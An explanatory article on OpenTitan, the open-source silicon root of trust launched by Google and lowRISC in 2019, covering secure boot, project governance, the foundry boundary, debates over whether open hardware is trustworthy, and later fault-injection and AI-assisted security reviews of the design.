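# The 2019 launch of OpenTitan, an open-source silicon root of trust backed by Google

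## What a root of trust does, and how Google's Titan chip led to OpenTitan

OpenTitan is an open-source design for a silicon root of trust, a small security chip that checks a computer's start-up code before any of that code runs. Every other security check in the machine depends on this chip working correctly. Google and lowRISC, a non-profit engineering company in Cambridge, England, made the project public on 5 November 2019 with a few industrial and academic partners. In the launch post, *OpenTitan* (2019), Google presented it as the first open-source project of its kind. By March 2026, Chromebooks with an OpenTitan chip were on sale, as Google announced in *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026).

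OpenTitan grew out of Titan, a chip that Google had designed for its own servers and whose plans it kept private. Most of OpenTitan's purpose, and much of Google's reason for wanting it, comes from that earlier chip.

### Why the checking has to start in hardware

A computer runs several programs before its operating system starts. *Titan in depth* (Savagaonkar and Porter, 2017) describes the usual order in a Google server. A management controller on the circuit board lets the main processor out of reset, the state in which a chip has power but executes nothing. The processor then loads firmware, the low-level software that starts a device, from a flash memory chip on the board. The firmware sets up the hardware and loads a boot loader from disk, and the boot loader loads the operating system.

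Whoever controls an early program in this series controls the later ones. Altered firmware can load an altered operating system, or hide from any scanner that the operating system runs. Wiping the disk may not help, because the firmware is stored on a separate memory chip. Data Center Knowledge noted in 2017 that governments had been finding firmware attacks that could survive reinstalling the operating system.

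The standard defence is secure boot, a start-up procedure in which each piece of code must have a valid digital signature before it runs. To sign firmware, its maker first computes a hash of the file, a short number that changes if even one bit of the file changes. The maker then processes the hash with a private key that no one else has. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the maker signed exactly that file. The public key cannot create signatures, so a manufacturer can safely put a copy in every device.

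With secure boot, the firmware checks the boot loader and the boot loader checks the operating system. But something has to check the firmware, and another program that did so would itself need checking. "You can't just ask the code itself," as Google put it in *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025). The chain of checks has to begin with code that nobody can rewrite after manufacture, on a component that starts before everything else. Nothing inside the machine checks that code, so the machine's owner needs some other reason to trust it.

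### Titan's start-up sequence

Titan sits on the wires between the boot flash and the component that reads it, so the server can read its firmware only through Titan. It also connects to the board's reset circuit. McCune and Altherr (2017), in *A Vendor-Agnostic Root of Trust for Measurement*, contrast this design with the Trusted Platform Module, or TPM, the standard security chip in many computers. A TPM is typically outside the path between the flash and the component that reads it, so a machine can start and run without using the TPM until a program needs a key stored there.

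Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip* sets out what happens at power-on, and the workshop slides of Johnson and Rizzo (2018), *Titan silicon root of trust for Google Cloud*, add the details of how Titan checks itself:

1. Titan holds the server's processor in reset and begins to run its own boot ROM, read-only code that the factory builds into the silicon.
2. Titan tests its own logic and memory. If a test fails, nothing further happens.
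3. The boot ROM takes the newer of two stored copies of Titan's bootloader and checks the signature. If that copy fails, it tries the other, and if both fail the chip freezes. The bootloader then checks Titan's main firmware in the same way.
4. Titan's firmware reads the server's boot firmware out of flash and checks its signature. Until the check succeeds, the processor cannot reach the flash.
5. If the signature is valid, Titan releases the processor, and the server's firmware goes on to check the boot loader and the operating system.
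6. Titan keeps watching the traffic to the flash while the server runs, and turns any unauthorised command into a harmless one.

Google calls the result first-instruction integrity, meaning that its engineers know which code a machine ran from the first instruction after power-on. They can know this because the processor executes nothing from the flash before step 5, and by then Titan has read every byte the processor is about to load.

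McCune and Altherr concede that the "first instruction" of a modern machine is hard to pin down, so they take it to mean the first data loaded from any permanent memory that can be rewritten. This includes more than the firmware itself, because the same flash memory may hold corrections to the processor's internal microcode or software for a separate controller that Intel builds into its chipsets. Titan does not have to interpret this data as long as Google knows what it should contain.

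The guarantee covers which code ran, not the quality of that code. If Google signs buggy firmware, Titan still allows it to run.

Putting a chip in this position had drawbacks. The bus between the processor and flash cannot make the sender wait, so Google ran it more slowly than normal to give Titan time to decide, which lengthens start-up. To keep slow updates from delaying a restart, Google stored two copies of the firmware and rewrote one while the other was in use, which took roughly twice the flash space. McCune and Altherr also say the team was unsure at first whether the arrangement would be fast or reliable enough for production. Its early boards had to allow for a version without Titan in the path.

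### A server altered in transit

Google's engineers had in mind an attack in which someone intercepts a server after it leaves the manufacturer, rewrites its boot flash to add a spying program to the firmware Google had signed, and sends the server on. McLellan (2018), in *Google's Titan*, reports a talk in which Scott Johnson, one of the chip's designers, asked "how do we even know it is our equipment?" McLellan also recalls the stories of the US National Security Agency intercepting shipments of Cisco routers. Journalists at SiliconANGLE (2017) pointed to a related worry, that someone could tamper with servers before they left the factory.

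A technician installs the server and switches it on. Titan passes its own tests and signature checks and starts normally, because the attacker has not touched it. It then computes the hash of the boot flash contents. The firmware has changed, so the hash no longer matches the one Google signed, and the attacker does not have the private key needed to sign a new one. Titan raises an alert and the processor stays in reset, so none of the attacker's code runs. In a server without a root of trust, the processor would have run the spying program first, and that program could then have shown a clean copy of the firmware to any software that checked it.

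A more careful attacker might install an old version of the firmware that Google signed but later found to be faulty, so its signature is still genuine. Google Cloud's account of boot integrity describes a further control, called measured boot, in which each layer of software records a hash of the next layer before starting it. Every server needs a credential, a key with a certificate, to communicate with the rest of the fleet. Google stores that credential in encrypted form, and Titan unlocks it only if the recorded hashes match the versions the machine should be running. A server with outdated firmware may therefore start, but it cannot prove its identity to other machines, and it receives no work until an automated repair fixes it.

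Two attacks remain. One is to replace Titan with a counterfeit, which Titan's identity system is meant to expose. The other is to tap the wires between Titan and the processor and capture the credential after Titan unlocks it. Google Cloud plans for this second attack, and newer Google hardware addresses it with roots of trust built into the larger chips, where there are no exposed wires to tap.

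### Identity, keys and logs

Google can detect a counterfeit Titan because each genuine chip gets its identity at the factory. There, the chip generates a secret from its own random number generator and burns it into microscopic fuses. All its later keys derive from this secret, which the factory's equipment never receives. The chip outputs only a public key, which Google records in a database. According to Google Cloud, the process takes place in a locked room with four cameras, and no person is inside while it runs. When a server joins the network, Google's systems look up its Titan's public key in the database to confirm that the chip is one of Google's.

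The same keys give Google a way to recover from bugs in Titan's own firmware. Each firmware version can derive the keys for its own version number and all earlier ones, but not later ones. When Google fixes a serious flaw, it raises the version number and issues new server credentials locked to the new key. A Titan that still runs the faulty version cannot unlock them, so its server drops out of the fleet until it has the update. The boot ROM, however, has to be small and free of bugs, as McLellan observes, because nobody can change it once the design has gone to the factory.

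Titan also protects audit logs, the records of who did what on a machine. It keeps a counter that can only go up, pairs each log entry with the counter's next value, and signs the pair. Deleting an entry leaves a gap in the numbering, and editing one makes its signature invalid. An administrator with full control of the server could still destroy the log, but not without being detected.

### From servers to phones

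Google designed the first Titan chips in 2014 but did not discuss them publicly for some time. Hölzle presented Titan on 9 March 2017 at the company's Cloud Next conference in San Francisco (Hölzle, 2017, *Bolstering security across Google Cloud*). Savagaonkar and Porter published a technical account on 24 August that year.

Titan M, a version for phones with a different mix of functions, followed in the Pixel 3 in October 2018. According to Xin (2018), in *Titan M makes Pixel 3 our most secure phone yet*, it records the last safe version of Android, so that an attacker cannot move the phone back to a vulnerable one, and limits how often anyone can guess the passcode. Modadugu and Richardson (2018), in *Building a Titan*, write that the chip is wired directly to the phone's side buttons, which stops a remote attacker from faking a press to approve a payment. Its firmware cannot be updated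 without the owner's passcode, even by Google. The phone line has continued, and TNW's *Google's new Tensor G6 brings performance, efficiency, and post-quantum security* describes the Titan M3 in the Pixel 11.

### Why Google wanted an open design

Before Titan, Google used off-the-shelf chips as its roots of trust. It had shipped devices with them since 2009, and the vendors gave it little or no access to the source code. Google says in its 2025 account that by 2014 it had concluded that it could not reach the level of assurance it wanted with chips it could not inspect. The chips were also becoming harder to match to its products in size, function and cost.

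Transparency was a motive for Titan itself, years before OpenTitan. Johnson presented the chip at Hot Chips, a conference on processor design, on 20 August 2018, and he and Dominic Rizzo spoke at a workshop on secure hardware nine days later. "Transparent development, full-stack" was on their list of requirements for the chip, alongside verified start-up and physical security. They meant transparency for Google. Their slide on why the company made its own chip gives "complete ownership, auditability, build local expertise" as the first reason. Modadugu and Richardson wrote about Titan M in the same spirit that October: "We know what's inside, how it got there, how it works". Pixel owners and cloud customers did not have that knowledge. Xin promised that outside researchers would be able to audit Titan through open-source firmware "in the coming months", but they still would not have been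 able to inspect the circuit design.

A reader commenting on *Hot Chips 2018*, Cutress's (2018) live notes from Johnson's talk, asked how anyone else was supposed to trust Google if Google trusted only itself. People at Google had already begun to answer that question. In September 2017, McCune and Altherr argued that a separate root of trust would be most useful if outsiders could inspect the design and build it themselves. They complained that processor makers' protections, such as Intel's Boot Guard, were opaque, did not carry over to other platforms, and required a business agreement that put them out of reach of small organisations and independent researchers. Johnson ended his talk with a plan for an "Open Titan", and with a Silicon Transparency Working Group that Google had set up with lowRISC and the university ETH Zurich.

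By the launch in November 2019, Rizzo was leading OpenTitan at Google, and he applied the argument to Google's own product. In a press briefing covered by Computerworld's *OpenTitan* (2019), he said that Titan, like every other root of trust, was proprietary. Their makers claimed security, "but you really have to take a leap of faith". He also called the existing chips inflexible, since each worked with only certain vendors' devices and platforms, and a company that rented computing from several cloud providers could not get the same hardware protection across all of them. Publishing a design immediately addresses the secrecy of the published parts, but it does much less for compatibility until other manufacturers and cloud providers adopt the design, which was outside Google's control.

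OpenTitan also had a commercial benefit for Google. In 2025 the company described it as a low-cost, commoditised root of trust that it could use across its own products. A year later it added that anyone who wants the chip can buy it from a commercial partner or manufacture it themselves, so they need not depend on a single supplier. This differs somewhat from how Google sold Titan in 2017, when SiliconANGLE reported that the company hoped the chip would win security-conscious customers from Amazon and Microsoft. McLellan's report of the Hot Chips talk helps to explain the change, because it shows that by 2018 Google regarded the basic security mechanisms and digital logic of such a chip as commodities. Google would lose little advantage by publishing them, and other companies could share the cost of development. Google has since bought OpenTitan chips from Nuvoton, a chipmaker that backed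 the project from the start and manufactures the first OpenTitan part.

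## What was announced in November 2019, and what stayed closed

Google and lowRISC each published an announcement on 5 November 2019. Google's, by Rizzo and Royal Hansen, a vice president, presents OpenTitan as a way to give the rest of the industry the kind of protection that Titan gave Google's servers. lowRISC's, *Announcing OpenTitan, the First Transparent Silicon Root of Trust*, is by Bradbury and Hopper (2019), its chief technology officer and chair. They were at least as interested in designing chips collaboratively in the open as in extending that protection. They called OpenTitan the "ideal test case" for this approach and expected it to produce a library of reusable circuit designs as well as a security chip.

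That day, the public got a GitHub repository containing hardware source code, software and documentation, but nobody had yet made a chip from it.

Both announcements list the same three principles. Transparency meant that anyone could inspect, evaluate and contribute to the design and its documentation, and lowRISC's announcement also included the firmware. High quality meant a "logically secure" design with reference firmware, tests and technical documentation. "Logically" limits the promise to the digital logic, since a finished chip's resistance to probes and lasers also depends on its layout and manufacture. Flexibility meant that the design would suit any vendor's products, from servers and network cards to phones and home routers. Outsiders could begin to test the transparency on launch day by opening the repository, but quality and flexibility were goals for a product that did not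 exist yet.

### Who took part

Google contributed engineers, money and its experience with Titan. lowRISC managed the project and wrote part of the design. Luca Benini's research group at ETH Zurich supplied the processor.

Western Digital, which makes disk drives, described its part more precisely than most. Its press release (Western Digital, 2019) lists contributions to the initial overall design, to individual hardware blocks and to firmware. The company's research head, Richard New, wrote in *Making Data Infrastructure Safer and More Transparent with OpenTitan* that it intended to progress from a stand-alone reference chip to a version inside its own disk controllers.

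The evidence for the other two companies is mainly statements of intent, which OpenTitan collected in its repository. G+D Mobile Security, part of the German group Giesecke+Devrient, makes certified security products. Its chief executive, Carsten Ahrens, committed the company to making OpenTitan the first open-source root of trust to pass certification, in which an outside laboratory tests a chip against a published standard. Nuvoton already sold security chips for servers and PCs, and hoped that an open design would help it make more trustworthy ones. In these statements, neither company specified any engineering work it had done by November 2019. Years later, the non-profit lowRISC wrote in *Adopting best-in-class secure hardware becomes easier, faster and more affordable* that its partners had contributed both money and engineers from the start, but it did not break this down by company.

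Rizzo told the press that half of the contributions now came from outside Google. Computerworld's report of the briefing does not specify whether he was counting people, lines of code or commits (individual changes submitted by developers). The totals were modest. Google's *OpenTitan at One Year* (2020) gives figures that imply 48 people had contributed by the launch, and puts the number of commits at 2,500, including work on the processor. The half from outside Google would also include work by engineers at lowRISC, which Google was helping to fund. Rizzo's figure is therefore decent evidence that other organisations did real work on the design, but weaker evidence about who directed it.

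### How independent lowRISC was

lowRISC began in the University of Cambridge's computer science department in 2014. It is a community interest company, a British legal form for businesses that exist to benefit a community. SiliconANGLE's *Google launches OpenTitan project to enable more secure silicon chips* (2019) reported that Google had "transferred stewardship" of OpenTitan to lowRISC, which might suggest a handover at launch. But Drewry, Eckert and colleagues, in *lowRISC*, date the project's charter to 2018, so lowRISC had probably held the role during the private phase as well.

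Google had close ties to lowRISC, OpenTitan's steward. In May 2019, lowRISC (2019) announced that two Google engineers, Rizzo and Ron Minnich, had joined its board together with Benini. On the same day, Google (2019) described its support as funding, strategic help and legal help, and named six board members. Google employees held two of the six seats, and Benini's group was another partner in the project. On the day of the launch, lowRISC appointed Andy Hopper, a Cambridge professor who had co-founded thirteen companies, as Independent Chair. Even so, Mullins wrote in *Andy Hopper joins lowRISC CIC board as Independent Chair* that the board looked forward to working with Hopper to deepen its relationships with "partners like Google".

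The board has considerable power over OpenTitan. Under lowRISC's undated *Technical Charter*, a majority of the board appoints the first members of the Steering Committee that oversees the project, and a majority must also approve any change to the project's goals. The committee normally decides by unanimous vote, but any voting member can refer a deadlock to the board. The board also appoints a Project Director, who sits on the committee and can approve or reject formal design proposals alone. Rizzo was the director, though Western Digital's press release identifies him as "OpenTitan Lead, Google Cloud". The project's own collection of partner statements quotes him making almost the same remark as "OpenTitan Project Director, lowRISC".

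Google could not outvote the rest of the board, but it paid for part of lowRISC's work, and a Google employee directed the project. lowRISC's non-profit status alone was therefore not much of a guarantee against Google's influence, though none of these facts shows that Google overruled its partners.

### The licence

The licence gave outsiders better protection. The Apache License 2.0 covers everything in the OpenTitan repository except where the project notes otherwise. Anyone may use the design, change it, manufacture it and sell the result without paying a fee. The licence is also permissive, so a company that improves the design does not have to publish its improvements. Contributors keep their copyright, but under the agreement attached to the charter they cannot withdraw the permission they gave. If Google or lowRISC lost interest, another group could carry on from the published code.

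Each contributor licenses any of its patents that its contribution would necessarily infringe, to protect people who build the design from later lawsuits by contributors. A company that claims in a lawsuit that the design infringes a patent loses its own patent licences for the design. lowRISC holds the OpenTitan trademark, and the project's committees set the standard a product must meet to be certified under that name. A manufacturer can sell a modified, closed version of the design, but it needs lowRISC's permission to use the name.

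### The parts of the chip

OpenTitan is a small computer with its own processor, memory and software. Google's announcement lists the main parts but hardly explains them, so some of the details below come from technical papers from 2024, when the design was much further along.

The processor, Ibex, uses RISC-V, an open instruction set (the list of basic commands a processor understands). Work on it started in 2015 under the name Zero-riscy. According to lowRISC's *History* of the processor, its developers simplified an earlier design to demonstrate how small a RISC-V processor could be. ETH Zurich contributed it to lowRISC in December 2018. Ibex handles 32 bits at a time and executes instructions in order, which makes it slow beside a laptop's main processor, but it only runs the security chip's own firmware. It was the most mature part of the project. Academic and industrial teams had already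 manufactured it several times, as lowRISC's *Six more weeks of Ibex development* notes.

Cryptographic coprocessors are circuits that each do one kind of calculation much faster than Ibex could in software. *Unleashing OpenTitan's Potential* (2024) describes several, including one for AES, a standard method of encryption, and others for the SHA-256 and SHA-3 hash functions. The hashing circuits also compute HMAC and KMAC, which combine a message with a secret key so that only someone with the key can produce the right result. When OpenTitan checks firmware, a hashing circuit can process the file while Ibex handles the other steps.

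The hardware random number generator supplies unpredictable numbers for making keys. It needs a source of physical noise because software alone always gives the same output from the same starting state.

In the key hierarchy, the chip derives many working keys from a few root secrets. Each derivation is one-way, so a thief who obtains a working key cannot calculate the root secrets from it. The 2024 design stores the root secrets in fuses, as Titan does, and a separate circuit called the key manager protects them from the chip's own software.

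The chip needs volatile memory for work in progress, which is lost when the power goes off, and non-volatile memory for firmware and stored data. *TitanCFI* (2024) gives the size of the volatile memory as 128 kilobytes. The flash memory corrects errors and scrambles both the data and the addresses, so someone who read the memory cells directly would find the data unreadable and out of order.

These parts work together during secure boot. Like Titan, OpenTitan verifies its own software before any other software, beginning with code in read-only memory. The public keys for the first check belong to the "silicon creator", the company responsible for the chip. Google's list also includes connections to the rest of the machine and unspecified "defensive mechanisms".

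### The foundry boundary

Bradbury and Hopper wrote that the project had opened "virtually everything that can be opened (up to the 'foundry boundary')". A foundry manufactures chips, and design material beyond this boundary belongs to the foundry and stays closed.

Engineers write a chip's digital circuits as RTL, or register-transfer level code, which describes what the chip stores and computes at each tick of its clock. A program then translates the RTL into a list of logic gates and the wires between them. Layout software positions each gate and wire using a physical design kit, a set of files from the foundry describing what its factory can make and how the components behave. The foundry then produces the chip from the finished layout.

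| Layer | What it contains | Open or closed |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | The software that runs on the security chip | Reference firmware open; a chip vendor's own software usually closed |
| RTL | Source code for the digital circuits, with tests and documentation | Open |
| Gate-level design | The logic gates and connections generated from the RTL | Open, according to Rizzo |
| Physical design kit | The foundry's layout rules and component data | Closed |
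| Foundry and analogue components | Memory cells, power circuits, sensors, the physical source of randomness | Closed |
| Fabrication | The manufacturing process itself | Closed |

Rizzo's claim about the gate level needs qualifying. A manufacture-ready gate list normally refers to components from a particular foundry's library, and the project cannot publish the internal designs of those components.

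lowRISC's current project page gives the clearest list of what a company must still obtain before it can build an OpenTitan chip: analogue circuits, foundry components and vendor-specific software. These are proprietary to chip vendors as well as foundries, so "foundry boundary" is a slightly generous name. Some of the closed material comes from the companies that sell the chips.

Some of the parts described above are themselves only partly open. Anyone can read the digital logic that processes the random number generator's output, but the analogue circuit that produces the noise is closed. The logic that scrambles data on its way into memory is also public, but the memory cells are closed. Google compared the open design to the Linux kernel, which needs other software built around it to make a complete operating system.

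What "can be opened" depends on the foundries' consent as much as on engineering. Google and the company eFabless later backed an open physical design kit that reveals a chip's design down to its transistors. But at the time of a post about it on bunnie studios, a hardware designer's blog, the partnership supported only simpler chips on 90 to 180 nanometre processes, which are several generations old. The design software can be closed too. *Open Se Cura*, a later project that put selected OpenTitan components on a 16-nanometre chip, used open tools for physical design and closed ones to fill the gaps.

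### How much of the design existed

The partners had worked together for more than 18 months before the launch, so they started no later than spring 2018. An early introduction to the OpenTitan code describes the repository as private and the work as "embargoed". The public had not seen the code, but Johnson had mentioned the plan at Hot Chips, and The Next Platform's *Getting To The Root Of Security With Trusted Silicon* (2018) had reported it.

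With the code, an outsider could read the design and try parts of it on an FPGA, a chip that can be reconfigured to act as different digital circuits. The early introduction already lists a guide to doing this. Testing on an FPGA can show whether the logic works as its designers intended. But an FPGA's physical circuits differ from those of a manufactured OpenTitan chip, so the tests cannot show how well that chip would withstand a laser attack or how good its source of randomness would be.

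Much of the project was still missing at launch. Google's count a year later implies that OpenTitan started with 16 hardware blocks, compared with 29 by December 2020. Test code for the hardware grew from 30,000 lines to more than 65,000 over the same period. Testing matters more for a chip than for most software, because nobody can correct a circuit after manufacture. At launch, reviewers also had to judge the code without the project's security model, which explains how the chip should receive its identity, start securely and pass from one owner to another. The project published that model during the first year.

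Rizzo told reporters that Google was releasing the project "mid development" for others to inspect and improve, and Bradbury and Hopper called the launch the "mid-point of the project". That estimate proved optimistic, because the partners did not freeze the RTL for their first test chips until June 2023, according to Google's *OpenTitan RTL freeze* (2023). By that measure, the public joined about a third of the way through the digital design, with the layout and manufacture of a chip still to come.

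## Does an open design make a security chip more trustworthy?

The launch argument for an open security chip has three steps:

1. Outsiders can read the design.
2. By reading it, they find flaws early.
3. Buyers then need less blind trust in the chip's makers.

Google made the argument in almost these words in its launch post.

Outsiders can read OpenTitan's digital logic, though not the material beyond the foundry boundary. It is less certain that they will find the flaws, because publishing code does not oblige anyone to read it, and few people can review a chip's source code for security. To be caught early, a hardware flaw also has to be found before manufacture. Inspecting the design also does not show customers that the chip they receive matches it.

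### Huang's objection

In December 2019, a month after OpenTitan's launch, the hardware designer Andrew "bunnie" Huang argued that "open hardware is precisely as trustworthy as closed hardware". Huang strongly supports open hardware, but he wrote in *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?*, on his bunnie studios blog, that he had no inherent reason to trust either kind. He came to this view by building an open-source laptop, which the press insisted on presenting as a more trustworthy computer.

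His argument begins with why people can trust open software. Developers usually keep their code in Git, which hashes each change together with the hash of the change before it, so anyone who secretly rewrites an old change alters every later hash. The developers also hash and sign the finished program, and for some projects an outsider can compile the same source code and get an identical file. No user could review the Linux kernel's more than 25 million lines alone, but experts can review them, and a user's computer can confirm that its copy is the one they approved. The computer can check this just before running the program, which leaves an attacker almost no time to change the copy after the check.

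Huang argues that there is no "hardware hash function". To compare a modern chip with its design in full detail, a laboratory has to strip it layer by layer under an electron microscope, which destroys it, or use an imaging machine the size of a building. In practice, buyers use a different chip from the one that was checked. Couriers, customs officials and warehouse workers handle a product on its way to the buyer. An attacker can even buy one, tamper with it, and return it in its original box for the shop to sell again. Huang considers the factory no safer. When he worked in the chip business, he edited masks, the stencils that print a chip's circuits, and found chips "surprisingly malleable" even after the design was supposedly final.

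This is a particular problem for a root of trust, because the check on software depends on it to compute hashes correctly. An altered chip could report that malicious firmware matches the approved version. Publishing more of the design would not solve this. Huang argues that even a complete set of masks would be of little use without a way to compare them with the buyer's chip, and OpenTitan's partners publish much less than that.

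Huang called OpenTitan a "laudable and valuable" part of a trustworthy system but said it could not protect a user's private matters by itself. A perfect security chip does not help if the keyboard or display has a backdoor. His own project, Betrusted, was a simple device for messages and passwords, with a keyboard that owners could inspect by holding it up to a light. He chose an FPGA for its processor. The owner loads the design after buying the chip and can vary where each piece of logic goes, so an attacker at the factory cannot know which cells to alter. The FPGA itself was a closed product, which Huang accepted as a compromise.

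Huang's objection to the last step of the launch argument is sound, but he goes too far in calling open hardware "precisely as trustworthy" as closed hardware. The buyer of a closed chip has to trust both its designers and everyone who handled it afterwards. With an open chip, other people can at least check the designers' work, and Huang grants that open hardware can embody a more correct and transparent design intent. A reader of his post commented that the main difference is "who you have to decide to trust". Huang was also thinking of individuals who might face a hostile government. A company like Google, which records each chip's public key at the factory, has less reason to worry about interference during shipping.

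### Looking inside a finished chip

Huang later worked on the missing check himself. Silicon is transparent to some infrared light, so a camera can photograph a chip's circuits through its back without damaging it. Huang (2023) introduced a way to do this with a lightly modified digital camera. The pictures are too coarse to show individual transistors, so he combined them with self-tests, in which the chip checks its own fine detail. A malicious chip could contain extra circuitry that fakes the self-test, but the pictures would reveal circuitry of that size. At first he focused every image by hand and picked the few sharp ones from dozens. A year later, in bunniestudios' *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*, he reported refining the technique and hoped it would be the "missing link" that let him replace expensive FPGAs with ordinary chips.

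In *What It Is, Why I'm Doing It Now*, Huang (March 2026) presented such a chip, the Baochip-1x. He had fitted his own processor into unused space on a security chip by Crossbar. According to bunniestudios' *Baochip-1x*, the source code is public for every part that computes on data. The closed parts include the internal bus, the USB interface and the analogue circuits. Huang compares these to wires because data should pass through them unchanged, which an outsider can test. He admits that such tests cannot definitively rule out a backdoor inside them.

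bunniestudios' *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026) provides the best evidence of progress. Malicious code has to be stored somewhere, so Huang looks for hidden memory. A few extra kilobytes would not noticeably change the chip's size or power use, but even the smallest memory block is easy to see in infrared images, and the blocks in the Baochip-1x matched those in the source code. Huang estimates that inspection reduces what an attacker could hide from several kilobytes to a few dozen bytes. He is less confident about catching a factory insider who can customise the memory cells. He calls that "a coin toss", although he thinks detection is probable with the chip's 22-nanometre process.

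The gap has therefore narrowed for large additions to a chip, but small changes by a skilled insider could still go unnoticed. The method also makes an open design more valuable, because an inspector has to know how many memory blocks the chip should have. Huang tested a chip that he had packaged for infrared imaging, so his results may not apply to the OpenTitan chips that Nuvoton makes.

### Five ways a chip can fail its owner

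An open design helps most with honest design mistakes, because the flaw is in the published RTL, where anyone who can read the code has a chance of finding it. With the Baochip-1x, for example, a reader called zach looked up the source code of the AES encryption circuit and commented on Huang's post that its protection against side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from a chip's power use, emissions or timing, seemed out of date. He suggested OpenTitan's AES circuit as a better model. Huang, who had not designed or reviewed that part, thought zach might well be right, but the factory had already made the first chips, so it was too late to change them.

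Openness still helps against a deliberate backdoor in the RTL, but less. Anyone who adds one to the project's code has to do so in public, under a name or account, and the project's history preserves the change. But a good backdoor would look like an ordinary mistake, and reviewers might miss it for the same reasons they miss real ones. OpenTitan's licence also allows closed modifications, so a manufacturer could add a backdoor to its private copy of the design, and reading the public code would not reveal it.

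If a foundry alters a chip, the published design doesn't change, so no one can detect the alteration by reading the design. The owner has to examine the chip itself, for example with infrared imaging, and can then compare it with the open design.

If someone swaps the chip in transit, a data centre can detect the substitute by checking its key against a database, as Google does with Titan. This works whether or not the design is open. An open design might make a working imitation easier to build, but the imitation would still lack a registered key. Someone who buys a single laptop has no such database and must rely on the manufacturer to vouch for the chip.

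Finally, even if a chip is correct in every detail, an attacker can steal it and attack it physically. One method is fault injection, where the attacker disturbs the chip, for example with a laser, so that it skips or corrupts a security check. Publishing the design does not make the chip more resistant to these attacks. It lets more people test the protections but also gives attackers a description of them.

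### Attackers can read the design too

While still designing the chip, OpenTitan's engineers acknowledged in *SYNFI* (Nasahl, Osorio and colleagues, 2022) that attackers could find weaknesses in the open design, and that the project therefore had to verify its protections rigorously. They built a tool to check them before manufacture.

Many protections against fault injection rely on redundancy, such as doing a calculation twice and comparing the answers. The software that converts RTL into logic gates tends to remove duplicate circuits to save space, which can remove the protection. SYNFI therefore examines the resulting gates. It makes two copies of a small part of the circuit, adds a simulated fault to one, and uses a logic solver to check whether the fault could change the output without triggering an alarm.

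The team found that OpenTitan's AES circuit, which did not yet have protections against faults, was highly vulnerable. A single fault could be enough to break its security. They designed protections, tested the circuit again and contributed the changes to the project. Other parts passed, including the controller that keeps a chip in normal use from entering its debugging mode. The partners had not yet frozen the design for their first test chips, so the team found the flaws early enough to fix them.

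It is weaker evidence for the value of outside readers, because five of the seven authors did the work at Google and a sixth was at lowRISC. A company with a closed design could have run the same analysis in private, but this team could publish both the tool and the circuits, so anyone can repeat the work. Outside researchers also target the public design, as in *Chypothermia* (2026).

A rival chip shows more clearly how openness can help an attacker. TROPIC01, from the Czech company Tropic Square, is a security chip with a largely public design. In January 2026, testers from the wallet maker Ledger used a laser to get unauthorised firmware past its signature check. Ledger Donjon's *Laser Fault Injection on the TROPIC01 Open-Source Secure Element* explains that the published code had suggested where the weak spot might be. According to Tropic Square's *TROPIC01 Security Advisory* (2026),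 the company's own engineers then found that such an attack could expose confidential data. An attacker would need the device itself and laboratory equipment worth more than €30,000. Ledger's testers reported what they found, and Tropic Square disclosed the problem in June. It recommended measures for existing chips, but the full hardware fix would come only in new chips planned for late 2026.

Huang writes on bunniestudios that, as he understands Common Criteria, the international standard for certifying security products, a chip scores lower if public source code makes a flaw easier to find. He calls the system crazy. The scoring has some logic, since finding a flaw is part of the work of an attack, but secrecy only delays the discovery. Once someone leaks or reconstructs the design, the owners of a closed chip have the same flaw and fewer people looking for it.

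### Eight flaws found by AI agents

By late 2026, both sides could use AI to do this kind of reading with little effort. *MJOLNIR* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to search for security flaws in OpenTitan and two other open root-of-trust projects. One agent surveys the project, and others each examine one file. A reviewer agent then tries to reject their findings. For each finding that survives, another agent tries to write a test that triggers the flaw in the project's unmodified code.

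The agents also receive a short description of what the chip has to protect and from whom. Without it, they could easily misjudge code like OpenTitan's, which is deliberately unusual. Some of it checks a value twice in a row, and it represents true and false as 0x739 and 0x1d4 instead of 1 and 0, so that flipping a single bit cannot turn true into false or false into true. An agent without the description might report the second check as redundant, or overlook a place where it was missing.

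The team scanned the updatable part of OpenTitan's boot firmware and the top level of Earl Grey, its first complete chip design. The top level connects the chip's blocks and includes some of its own, such as the flash controller.

| Part of OpenTitan | Lines of code | Flaws reported | Reproduced by a test | Confirmed by maintainers | Cost of scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boot firmware | 1,300 | 3 | 2 | 3 | $47.34 |
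| Earl Grey top-level RTL | 23,500 | 5 | 5 | 5 | $146.16 |

All eight flaws were new to the maintainers. MacDonald and colleagues also count places where the code omits a protection that the project requires, so some of the eight may not give an attacker a way into a chip. The researchers are withholding the details until the projects fix the problems. An update can repair firmware but not finished circuits, and the researchers do not say whether the OpenTitan chips in Chromebooks have the five RTL flaws.

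More issues probably remain. The team scanned each part of OpenTitan only once, with Gemini 3.8 Flash, an inexpensive model. They scanned firmware from Caliptra, another of the projects, five times with the same model, and 16 of the 25 distinct issues appeared in only one scan. In a separate test on 34 known Caliptra bugs, the system found 10.

The results support the claim that reading an open design reveals real flaws, but weaken the claim that it reveals them early. The scans took place seven years after the launch, when OpenTitan chips were already on sale. If those chips contain the RTL flaws, public access did not expose the flaws before the chips went on sale. The study does not show that open chips have fewer flaws than closed ones, because it includes no closed chip. A company could also run similar agents on its private code. Four of the study's five authors did the work while at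 Google, so they were not quite outsiders.

Because OpenTitan's design is open, a customer, a rival chipmaker or an attacker can now check these parts of it for flaws without anyone's permission, for less than $200. An attacker may learn of a permanent hardware flaw long before the chip's owners can replace it.

### Laboratory tests on finished chips

Reading code cannot show how a manufactured chip responds to a laser, so Google, lowRISC and Nuvoton worked with Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute for applied cybersecurity. The institute's *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes how its researchers tested engineering samples and production chips. They assumed a highly capable attacker with the chip in hand. They exposed the silicon with chemicals and precision milling, then tried side-channel attacks and used lasers and electromagnetic pulses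 to inject faults. Their targets included the Ibex processor, the memory, the cryptographic circuits and OTBN, an accelerator for calculations with very large numbers.

The test tools are open as well. lowRISC's *OpenTitan's Physical Security Testing Framework* describes more than 230 tests, along with software that controls the laboratory equipment and firmware that runs on the chip. Some tests examine a single operation, and others attack the finished cryptographic software. Engineers can run the tests on an FPGA before manufacture and repeat them on the manufactured chip, and certification laboratories can use them too. The maker of a closed chip could also publish its tests, but outsiders would find the results harder to interpret without the design.

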